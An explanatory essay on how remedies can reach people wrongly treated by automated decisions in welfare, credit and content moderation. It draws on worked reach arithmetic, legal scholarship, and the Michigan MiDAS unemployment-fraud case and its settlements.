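# Designing remedies for people harmed by automated decisions at scale

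## What a remedy is, and how people drop out before they get one

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes so strongly that its output usually settles the result. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the software to decide about people, and it is often a different body from the developer that built it. When an automated decision is wrong, the deployer may owe the person a remedy: a reversed decision, corrected data, repayment, compensation, or an end to the practice that did the harm. Courts and complaints offices have long supplied remedies one case at a time, but one badly coded rule in a benefits system can produce thousands of wrong letters before anyone has finished hearing the first complaint. Lawyers, sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists are now working on how to design remedies for errors at this scale.

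Much of the evidence comes from welfare, consumer credit and content moderation. Welfare software decides whether a person qualifies for medical cover, food aid or cash, how much they get, and sometimes whether the state has overpaid them, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Credit software scores an applicant's file and uses the score to approve or refuse credit, or to set a limit or interest rate. Moderation systems on social media remove posts, make them harder to find and suspend accounts. Losing a post usually does less harm than losing a benefit, though some people earn their living from an account. The fields also differ in what a remedy can put right. An agency can repay a missing benefit with interest, but restoring a post about an election three days after the vote does not recover the readers it lost.

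*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) opens with a woman whose loan application an algorithmic system has denied. The lender explains that her credit history is too short and her debts too high for her income. If the refusal was a mistake because her file contains somebody else's debt, five things have to happen before she gets her loan. She has to learn of the decision, see that it may be wrong, complain to somebody with the power to change it, and win, and then somebody has to carry out the correction. The lender's explanation is little help with the second step, since "debts too high" reads the same whether or not the debts are hers. Stewart's example of a failure at the last step is a credit bureau that acknowledges an error but does not update the record.

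Her complaint is an act of contestation, which means arguing that a decision was wrong and should change, whether through a phone call, a newspaper story, a lawsuit or any other route. An appeal is a narrower, formal request for a second look at the decision, inside or outside the organisation that made it. In this literature, recourse means a change the person could make to get a better result next time, assuming the decision was right. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestation, which aims at a past one. "Pay off $3,000 and apply again" is good recourse advice for someone who owes the money, but the woman in the example would be paying a stranger's debt.

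*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers two definitions of a correct decision, which can conflict. Let y be 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if not. The "normatively correct" decision is to lend exactly when y = 1. But the lender cannot observe y, so it estimates p(x), the probability of repayment given features x such as income and debt, and lends when p(x) is above some threshold τ. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it matches what the applicant's true features and the true probability warrant. Suppose τ = 0.9 and a hundred applicants each have a true repayment probability of 0.85. Refusing them all is epistemically correct, even though about 85 of them would have repaid. Identifying those 85 requires evidence that the lender did not use, and that evidence may never appear if nobody makes the loans.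 An error like the stranger's debt is easier to deal with, because a reviewer can compare the file with the facts. The same is often true of welfare errors, since entitlement usually depends on facts that already exist.

The applicant also cannot tell whether the error in her case is isolated, such as a clerk mistyping a number, or the result of a shared fault, which is one error in a rule, model or data source that produces many wrong decisions. A matching rule that merges the files of people who share a name and a birthday is a shared fault. Her letter looks the same either way. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) start from this problem, pointing out that people may not know whether their treatment deserves redress until somebody compares it with the experience of others.

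### The arithmetic of reach

Reach is the share of wrongly treated people who in the end receive a remedy. If everybody has to pass the same five steps in order, reach is a product of conditional shares, each measured among the people who got past the step before:

reach = P(learns) × P(sees error | learns) × P(appeals | sees error) × P(wins | appeals) × P(result carried out | wins)

Take an invented lender that has wrongly refused 100,000 people.

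| Step | Share who pass it | People left | Extra remedies from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the decision | 80% | 80,000 | 57 |
| Sees an error | 60% | 48,000 | 76 |
| Appeals | 15% | 7,200 | 302 |
| Wins | 70% | 5,040 | 65 |
| Has the result carried out | 90% | 4,536 | 50 |

Four of the five shares look respectable, but reach is about 4.5%. If only the wrongly refused appealed, the lender's overturn rate, the share of decided appeals that change the original decision, would be 70%, which it could present as a success. But its appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, is only 7.2% among the wrongly refused, so the other 92,800 never appear in any appeal statistic.

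Because the shares multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth of its value gives about 454 more people a remedy. The steps differ in how much room they have to improve. If everyone who saw an error appealed, 30,240 people would get a remedy, whereas carrying out every successful appeal would bring the total only to 5,040. One percentage point at the appeal step yields six times as many remedies as one at the last step, so the lender should improve appeals first only if a point there costs less than six times as much. It might well cost more than that. The lender already has the names of the 504 people who won and got nothing, and a clerk could work through the list. An extra point of appeals means 480 more appeals from wrongly refused people, plus an unknown number from people the lender refused correctly, and somebody has to read them all.

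Changing one of these shares can also change the others. If the lender doubles the appeal share to 30%, but the new appellants have weaker evidence and win only half the time, the total is 7,776, not the 9,072 expected from doubling alone. A better letter of reasons could raise two shares at once by helping people both spot an error and prove it. If the share who see an error rises to 75% and the share who win rises to 80%, the total is 6,480, even though people who see an error are no more likely to appeal than before.

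Some remedies, such as look-backs, skip most of the chain. A look-back searches past decisions for everyone affected by a shared fault, without waiting for them to complain. If one bad matching rule caused 40,000 of the refusals, appeals would help about 1,814 of those people at the reach in the table, while a look-back that found and corrected nine in ten cases would help 36,000. But a look-back can begin only after someone discovers the fault, and often that is a person who appealed.

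Counts of people at each step are hard to get because those who drop out early leave no record. The records that do survive can mislead, as Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions shows. Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the cases, while not knowing the reason for the decision was the main obstacle in only about 7%. Stewart attributes this pattern to selection and does not treat it as a ranking of the barriers. That seems right, because a person who doesn't know why she was refused is unlikely to reach court.

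### Naming, blaming and claiming

Sociologists of law had run into this problem decades earlier, because they studied courts, and so only the few quarrels that reached them. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) proposed starting from the injury instead, and divided what follows into three transformations. Naming is telling oneself that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding someone else at fault and believing that something could be done. Claiming is telling that party and asking for a remedy. A claim becomes a dispute only when the other party rejects all or part of it. A delay counts as rejection if the claimant interprets it as resistance.

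Felstiner and colleagues use asbestos as their running example. Shipyard workers had taken it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis did not become a disease they could claim for until they stopped taking this for granted, a step called naming. A worker who then held the employer or the manufacturer responsible had moved on to blaming. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early. They thought naming might matter more than any later step.

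At the invented lender, 40,800 people see an error but do not appeal, more than drop out at any other step. The sociologists' scheme suggests looking for two groups among them. Some see the wrong figure and blame themselves, or nobody. Others know whom they blame but decide that a claim is not worth the trouble. A simpler appeal form helps only the second group. Automation can also make blaming harder, because it involves more parties, each with a reason to blame another. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, describes two companies that tried to shift responsibility. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The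 court rejected Workday's argument, and Air Canada's customer got compensation, but the job seekers and the customer had to argue over who was responsible before they could address what had gone wrong.

Small claims courts, fee waivers and legal aid help people who already have a dispute. Felstiner and colleagues suspected, though they had no measurements, that if education, money and confidence decide who gets that far, this help goes mostly to people who were already ahead. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 10,000 wrongly refused people who have all heard of the decision. In the better-off group, 60% see the error and a quarter of those appeal, which makes 1,500 appeals. In the other group, 30% see the error and a tenth of those appeal, which makes 300. If legal aid raises everyone's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, wins rise from 750 to 1,200 in the better-off group and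 from 150 to 240 in the other. The ratio is still five to one, so relative inequality is unchanged. But the gap grows from 600 people to 960, and five in every six of the new remedies go to the group that needed them less.

### Where the right to contest comes from

The legal argument about automated decisions goes back at least to *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008). Under American administrative law, an agency that decided about one person owed that person notice and a hearing, while an agency that made a rule for everyone had to publish the rule and take public comments. Citron argued that software does both jobs at once without the safeguards of either. Programmers have to translate a legal rule into code, and the translation can change the rule. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that led to further exceptions.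 A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The result would be a new policy that nobody had voted or commented on.

Citron's main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions on medical cover, food stamps and welfare after its launch in September 2004. Many of them happened because programmers had translated rules into code incorrectly. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year after it, when the national rate was 5.5%. Like the loan applicant, people who lost benefits could not readily tell whether the system had used incorrect facts about them or an incorrect version of the law.

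Citron gave several reasons why a hearing often would not sort this out, including vague notices and hearing officers who presume that the computer is right. The most interesting is cost. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the benefit of an extra safeguard against its expense. Suppose it takes $200,000 of expert time to find out what a piece of benefits software does, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. No court would order the examination. But if the same faulty rule has hit 40,000 people, the examination costs $5 per person, which makes it worth doing. Citron therefore wanted officials to look for errors themselves, as a form of inquisitorial quality control that would take over part of the work hearings can no longer do.

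By 2021, American proposals had moved so far towards governing whole AI systems in advance that they almost left out the individual. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to such governance, and they see it as a continuation of due process theory. The European Union already had a right of this kind in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation. Kaminski and Urban sort possible designs along two axes. The first runs from rules, such as requiring an answer within thirty days, to standards, such as requiring one within a reasonable time. The second runs from procedure, where the law guarantees only that someone will hear the objection, to substance, where it also specifies when the objector must succeed. Combining the ends of the two axes gives four archetypes.

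Under European law, any such right must also be effective. De Gregorio and Demková (2024) explain in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* that this requires access to a procedure that works in practice. It also requires giving people reasons for a decision, so they can judge whether going to court is worthwhile. They also worry that Europe's digital laws have created so many overlapping procedures that people will struggle to find the right one. In the table's terms, a new complaint procedure can lower the share of people who appeal if it confuses enough of them.

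### Justice for one person, correction of the system

A remedy can address both faulty systems, which were Citron's main concern, and the individuals they affect, who were Kaminski and Urban's. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a process in which the deployer corrects the individual decision, periodically reviews recurring complaints by theme, and publicly explains how appeals have changed its policy.

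Pi and colleagues found that redress for individuals and changes to the system often come separately. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut the hours of home care that many disabled and elderly people received, the state granted back pay but resisted auditing or withdrawing the algorithm, which it abandoned only after lawsuits and public outcry. The chatbot company Character.AI, by contrast, restricted minors' access to its chats under pressure from regulators and the press before any of the individual lawsuits against it was resolved. In Idaho, people whose Medicaid budgets had been cut by a formula won a replacement for it in 2017, but the state had still not finished putting the replacement in place by 2026. All 43 cases come from public sources such as court papers and news reports, so they cannot show how common each pattern is among disputes that never become public.

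A deployer might prefer to settle with individuals because it can then keep the rule and repair only a fraction of the damage. In the example of the 40,000 people caught by one matching rule, a lender that reverses every successful appeal but never asks what the appeals have in common repairs about 4.5% of the damage. If the lender instead changes the rule but doesn't look for past errors, it protects next year's applicants but leaves this year's without a loan. The choice also determines who does the work. Huang and Grote observe that a person who contests a decision has to detect the error herself, while developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable. As a middle course, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law review article, calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems.

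A deployer or an outside body can still learn a good deal about a system from complaints, if someone counts them properly. The method of Dai and colleagues compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system has dealt with. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and 17.5% of those reporting harm, it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Its members may just be more likely to report harm. But if we assume that their ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, then they suffer harm at no less than 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption, which no one can confirm from the reports alone. The method can also miss harm because of underreporting, the problem that Felstiner and colleagues feared. If a group suffers harm at twice the average rate but reports it half as readily, its share of the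 reports will equal its share of applicants, and the test will not flag it.

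## Telling people that an automated decision has been made

People can't challenge a decision until they learn of it, so the first share in the reach formula depends on the notice, the letter or message in which a deployer tells a person what it has decided. A good notice reaches the right person, who can find in it what the deployer decided, whether software made or shaped the decision, the deadline for challenging it, and where to send the challenge.

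Deployers can easily leave out that software was involved in a decision. This information matters because a claimant who knows that a program compared her file with her employer's wage records can ask to see those records, and her lawyer can ask who else the program flagged. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, reports on a meeting of British lawyers and campaigners, many of whom had worked with people who could not find out what part automation had played in decisions about them.

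American courts judge a delivery method by whether someone who really wanted the person to know might have chosen it. If the method fails, for instance because the letter comes back, the government has to take further reasonable steps. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud through a system that did badly on nearly all these points. Later lawsuits and audits documented the system in detail.

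### How a data mismatch became a fraud finding

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013, was designed to detect fraud, rule on it and collect the penalties. A contractor had recommended automation to overcome staff reluctance to find claimants guilty. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five former claimants, in December 2020.

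MiDAS compared claimants' files with their employers' wage reports. The agency asked employers to break each quarter's wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and assumed that the claimant had earned the same amount every week. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, supposedly earned $733.45 in each of thirteen weeks, or $9,534.85 for the quarter. If someone had earned the full $9,534.85 in four weeks of May and truthfully reported no wages for the other nine weeks, MiDAS would have concluded that they hid earnings in those nine weeks.

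When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen paperless contact got it in their online account, along with an email that told them to check the account but didn't mention fraud or eligibility. Everyone else got it by post at their last known address. Because MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, it also sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming and had little reason to log in or report a move. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Teddy Broe, who later sued, told the agency that he had missed its messages because he no longer used his account. When letters came back as undeliverable, MiDAS kept using the same address.

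The questionnaire did not explain what the agency suspected. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why she believed she had been entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. Three of the answers led to a finding of fraud even if she had answered no to the first question. One was "I needed the money", which must be true of most people who claim unemployment benefit. The other two were that somebody else had filed the claim or made the regular reports for her.

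If a claimant did not reply within ten days online, or fourteen by post, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Federal monitors found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases they examined arose this way. Missing the questionnaire in Michigan often caused the wrong decision, whereas people who miss a letter from the invented lender only lose the chance to correct one.

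The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest of 1% a month and a penalty of four times the amount, or twice the amount for a first finding under $500. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She got two notices with the same title and form number. One gave a reason for the overpayment, while the other accused her of deliberate deception without giving a reason. Such pairs often had different case numbers, and neither notice referred to the other. Nothing in the text of Cahoo's notices indicates that software was involved. The forms named the agency's director under the heading "authorized by", according to the same court's summary judgment ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

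Claimants had 30 days to appeal. Michigan accepted later appeals for good cause, but the notices did not mention this. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. If the claimant did not pay, the agency intercepted their tax refunds and then garnished their wages. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, said she first learned of the finding from the federal tax authority, after the agency had taken her refund.

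### What the state found when it checked

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed every finding made since October 2013, partly because of a settlement in another federal lawsuit. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud cases, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Findings reversed on review |
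|---|---|---|
| Computer decided, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flagged, investigator took over, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | not part of the review |

That makes about 44,100 reversed fraud findings, or 70% of the cases that nobody had appealed. In most of these cases, the agency still thought the claimant had received too much money, but no longer thought she had done so intentionally.

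Courts and newspapers usually quote another figure, an error rate of 93%, which comes from the first 22,427 cases the state reviewed, according to the Associated Press (2017). The federal court in *Cahoo* counted 67,740 accused individuals, but the cases in the table add up to 67,739, so the court almost certainly counted cases rather than people. The agency put the number of people at 49,910. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) says the agency's figure for the wrongly accused was about 40,000, but in May 2017 that was the agency's estimate of everyone under review. If the reversals were spread evenly across the accused, between 32,000 and 35,000 people were wrongly accused.

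The same May 2017 announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, gave reasons for the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of them. Another 15% occurred because a reviewer reached the claimant and learned something new. A better questionnaire might have collected that information years earlier.

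It is hard to say which of these decisions were automated. The table shows that the computer decided 64% of the unappealed cases, but the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might fit what the plaintiffs in the earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication". An employee entered the old answers of Hyon Pak, another of the *Cahoo* plaintiffs, and opened the files, and about four hours later an automatic process closed them with findings of fraud. An employee swore that she had decided the case herself. A law that requires deployers to disclose their use of software has to define that use broadly enough to cover cases like Pak's, or deployers will leave such cases out in good faith.

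### The wait for compensation

Grant Bauserman received notice in December 2014 that he owed the agency $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. That September he sued on behalf of everyone in his position, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. It later returned his money.

The lawsuit continued because refunds did not compensate people for what had happened in the meantime. The agency argued that the six-month filing period began with its original notices, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began on the day the agency first took a person's money. The ruling allowed Bauserman's and Broe's claims to proceed but excluded a third plaintiff. It also reduced the number of people who could be paid, as the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations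 of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges. In July 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that the state could owe damages for breaching its own constitution.

The state settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued and nine after the accusation, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people were due a share, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported. That is roughly a tenth of the wrongly accused, but the agency never collected anything from many of the others. Still, the lawyers had received 9,989 submissions through a website they set up to find eligible people, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*.

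On one day in May 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued Lillian Scott six notices under four case numbers. It later took her tax refunds and part of her wages. When she protested in 2018, the agency replied that she was too late. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals thought it unreasonable to expect her to work out the accusation against her from six documents. Nine years after the notices, it gave her 30 days to ask for a review.

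The *Cahoo* plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of everyone affected but could not. The District Court saw strong evidence that MiDAS had failed basic requirements of due process. However, a person who actually knew of the accusation cannot legally complain that the notice was defective, so the court would have had to determine separately what each person knew. This makes defective notice hard to litigate as a group, even when the same system caused it for everyone.

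### When to tell people, and how

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, such as a social media platform, to send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. Restrictions include removing a post, making it harder to find, stopping payments and suspending an account. The statement must include the facts and the rule the service relied on, any use of automated means to find the content or decide on it, and the ways to challenge the decision. The user must receive it by the time the restriction takes effect. This is especially useful when a platform pushes a post down the feed, because the user would probably never notice otherwise.

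Article 17 does not require advance warning, which seems right for moderation. Giving scammers two weeks' notice would leave their posts up for two weeks, and a platform can restore a post it removed wrongly. Advance warning seems more important when an agency is recovering an old overpayment, because the debt does not grow while the agency waits for an answer, and a family whose wages are garnished may miss the rent. In September 2015 a federal official told Michigan that claimants must have a chance to rebut a fraud allegation before the agency decides on it. Michigan's questionnaire reached claimants early enough, but they could not use it to rebut the allegation because it did not tell them what the allegation was.

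Deployers can also publish information. Leslie wants British public bodies to have a legal duty to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. Such records would help lawyers and journalists discover that a system exists, but a claimant would not learn from them that the system had cut her benefit. Public notice works better as a fallback for people the deployer has lost touch with. In the Bauserman settlement, an administrator mailed letters to everyone on a list, and anyone who did not get one could send in documents.

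Sending a notice through several channels costs little and protects against one of them failing. If post reaches 70% of people and email 60%, and the failures are unrelated, the two together reach 88%. The true figure will be lower, because the same misfortune can cut a person off from both. Davison was living in a homeless shelter when she phoned the agency in December 2014 and gave it her new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and seventeen days later it issued the fraud finding.

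More messages can also confuse people. Pak ignored two questionnaires because he thought they were duplicates of ones he had already answered. So a deployer should send the same notice by every route, under one case number. Michigan's courts have reached opposite results in cases involving separate case numbers. In Scott's case, the separate numbers made it harder for her to see that two notices concerned the same matter. In *Barnowski v. Cleary Univ* (2020), as summarized by the State Bar of Michigan, separate numbers helped to show that two letters concerned different employers, and the claimant lost her late appeal.

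Deployers prefer to count the appeal deadline from the day they post the letter, because they can prove that date. Counting from the day the person learns of the decision is fairer but can lead to disputes about when that was. The Digital Services Act gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain, counted from the day the platform informs them. Where a short deadline is unavoidable, an agency could count from the day of posting, restart the count whenever a letter is returned undelivered, and say in the notice that it accepts late appeals for good cause.

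### Ignored letters and forewarned fraudsters

Some people ignore notices however they arrive. Between Cahoo's questionnaire and the fraud finding a year later, somebody checked her online account 22 times, and she admitted to deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread. Better delivery alone would not have helped her. But the emails gave her no reason to think that this message was different, and she might have read one with "fraud" and a date in the subject line. Ignoring letters is also poor evidence of fraud. When examiners reviewed the Michigan cases, they overturned every finding that was based on a failure to reply. If someone doesn't reply, the agency can decide on the evidence it already has.

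There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how many people read and understand such notices, but Michigan's experience since MiDAS is suggestive. In a second lawsuit, workers complained that the agency had made them repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests. In June 2024 the agency urged people on its page *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* to log in to their online accounts regularly in case they had a message about the settlement, and gave a number to call about lost passwords. This time the message's title at least mentioned improper collections. The $55 million settlement for more than 23,000 workers won final approval in May 2025. The agency's announcement, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, lists plain-language instructions among the reforms. An agency could test whether plainer letters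 work by sending the old version to half of a random sample and the new one to the other half, then comparing replies.

The other objection is that notices warn fraudsters. According to Leslie, British authorities often refuse requests for information about automated systems, saying that disclosure would harm law enforcement, with little attention to whether it would. Secrecy can make sense while investigators are still collecting evidence that a suspect could destroy. In Michigan, most of the evidence was in employers' wage records, which claimants could not alter. Anyone who had worked while claiming benefits already knew she had done so, and she would learn of the agency's decision anyway once it started taking her wages. Article 17 addresses the concern with a narrow exception. A platform owes no statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, but it does owe one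 to an ordinary user whose post a filter has misclassified.

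## Giving reasons and evidence that a person can use

A person whose application is refused may want to know why, what she could change before applying again, or whether the refusal was a mistake. Deployers tend to answer all three questions with one short list of reasons, but the answers differ even when the decision rule is very simple.

Another invented lender gives applicants 2 points for every $10,000 of income, deducts 3 for every missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. One applicant earns $40,000 and has two missed payments on file. The lender refuses her, and the complete explanation is that she gets 8 points for income and loses 6 for missed payments, which leaves her with 2.

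To tell her what to change, the lender could give her a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Many such statements are true at once, so recourse methods look for the cheapest change. If x is her file, x′ is a changed version of it, and c(x, x′) is what the change would cost her, the method solves:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 5

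The advice is limited to changes she can make. She cannot now pay last year's bills on time, but she can try to raise her income. She is 3 points short and each extra $10,000 of income adds 2 points, so the advice is to earn $15,000 more.

But one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else. Without it her score is 8 − 3 = 5, and the lender should have approved her at her current salary. She can contest the decision on that ground, which she could not have worked out from the recourse advice.

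### How a true explanation can hide an error

The advice is accurate, since the lender would approve her at $55,000, but it takes the two missed payments as given. Recourse methods also exclude whatever a person cannot change, including her past record, which is where the error in her case is.

"With one missed payment we would have approved you" is just as true and would have helped her far more, but nothing ensures that the lender will choose that explanation. Huang and Grote give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, and she could see that hers was already below it, she would notice the error. If the explanation concerned something else, she would learn nothing about the error. A deployer with something to hide can also choose, from many true explanations, one that gives the applicant nothing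 to complain about. For data errors, Huang and Grote prefer a much simpler method, in which the bank shows the applicant her record, asks whether it is right, and reruns the application after any correction.

An explanation may conflict with common sense, for example by showing that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when common sense is right, such a conflict establishes only that the model errs somewhere among similar applicants. Most models err somewhere, and the decision about this applicant may still be correct.

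### Evidence that should change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues also ask what evidence should persuade a deployer by its own standards. The simplest case is a wrong entry in the file. The applicant has to prove the true value, and the corrected file has to produce a different result. If the invented lender's pass mark were 6, the applicant would be right about the stranger's payment but still have no claim to the loan.

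A person may also have relevant evidence that the model didn't use. If software flags a student for cheating, she can produce her drafts and the document's version history. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates a vegan patient at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets are often low in iron. But the patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%. However, he needs some medical knowledge to see this, and the hospital needs a person to judge his argument because the model has no input for it.

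The most technical kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A lender that retrains its model from a different random starting point may get one that is just as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision she deserves, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want deployers to tell the person concerned about this disagreement.

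The 30% describes how the lender chooses a model, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. The result also assumes that the data about her are correct. If all 100 models count the stranger's missed payment, all 100 may refuse her, and their agreement would make the refusal look correct. Checking her file takes less work than training 100 models and should come first.

### Letting people test the decision

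Stewart proposes a right to test a decision with changed inputs. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the same version of the system that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see the resulting scores, though not the model's inner workings. She, rather than the deployer, would choose what to vary. In an invented example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old engineer 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer now has to justify the difference, though the result does not win her the job.

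The loan applicant could enter one missed payment instead of two and see her score reach 5. She would still have to prove that the other missed payment was not hers, but she would know it was worth the effort. Huang and Grote likewise ask only for evidence strong enough to start a review, which they distinguish from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision.

People often do not know what to test. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. He knew about his condition but may not have realised that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker who knows the system and has seen earlier complaints. Stewart wants a standard set of tests to run whenever a person asks, with a report in plain language, so that asking for the tests takes about as much effort as requesting a credit report.

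An applicant may need many tests to rule out discrimination. A model might treat her no differently for being a woman or for being Black, yet treat her differently as a Black woman. Checking k yes-or-no characteristics means testing 2ᵏ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five characteristics and 63 for six. An applicant allowed 50 tests could therefore check every combination of five characteristics, but not of six.

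Stewart's collection of legal cases gives some support to the idea that evidence matters more than explanation. Among the cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had not. When people had evidence, their success rate was 94% whether the deployer had given a detailed explanation or none. Four people had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

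Selection affects these figures too, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and judges may grant access more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. In six cases against online platforms, the people suing had examined the algorithms thoroughly but lost because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

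### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Deployers object that testing would give away their models. Stewart calculates that 50 tests would explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a model with 10 to 50 inputs. This answers the objection well for a complicated model but not for a simple formula. At the invented lender, adding $10,000 of income raises the score by 2 and removing one missed payment raises it by 3, so two tests reveal both weights. A formula that adds up 49 weighted inputs would take 49 tests. A lender could reveal less by returning only "approve" or "refuse", or by letting people test only corrections to their own files, and the loan applicant needs just one test of a correction.

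The risk of gaming depends on what the system is for. Loan applicants already know that a higher income helps, and the lender can check for lies by asking for payslips. Fraud detection is different, because a thief who learns which transactions go unnoticed can make more of them. For such systems, Stewart would give access only to licensed representatives, or only after a delay. Stewart also points out that American civil rights groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending them matched applicants who differ only in a trait such as race, and that the predicted gaming never happened. But those tests are done by trained testers who are not trying to rent the flat themselves. Huang and Grote add that well-off people may be best placed to exploit what they learn about a model, which could worsen existing inequalities. They also warn that repeated tests can leak private information about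 other people, which is another reason to limit them.

Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. This assumes that few people would use it, just as only about 4% of American consumers with credit dispute their credit files each year. If testing worked well, more people might want it. Freiesleben and colleagues respond to the cost objection by arguing that a deployer who cannot afford to support contestation perhaps should not automate the decision. Critics whom Huang and Grote discuss reply that this holds software to a higher standard than the human officials it replaced, who seldom had to account for themselves so fully. Their objection has some force against training 100 models for every applicant, but very little against showing applicants their files and running the formula again.

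### What American lenders must disclose

Under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application. It must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't give her failure to reach the qualifying score as the only reason.

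The reasons must be accurate, but they can be very short. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The invented lender could therefore write "income" and "missed payments" without numbers. The applicant did miss a payment, so she would have no cause for suspicion.

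The commentary also accepts several ways of choosing the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or with everyone who applied. Suppose the averages at the invented lender look like this:

| | Points from income | Points from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 8 | −6 |
| People who only just passed | 8 | −3 |
| Everyone who applied | 12 | −3 |

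The applicant falls short only on missed payments when compared with people who barely passed. Compared with everyone, she is 4 points short on income and 3 on missed payments, so income is listed first. The choice of comparison hardly matters when there are only two factors, because the lender can list both. But if there are thirty factors and the lender can list only four, that choice could determine whether she is told about missed payments at all.

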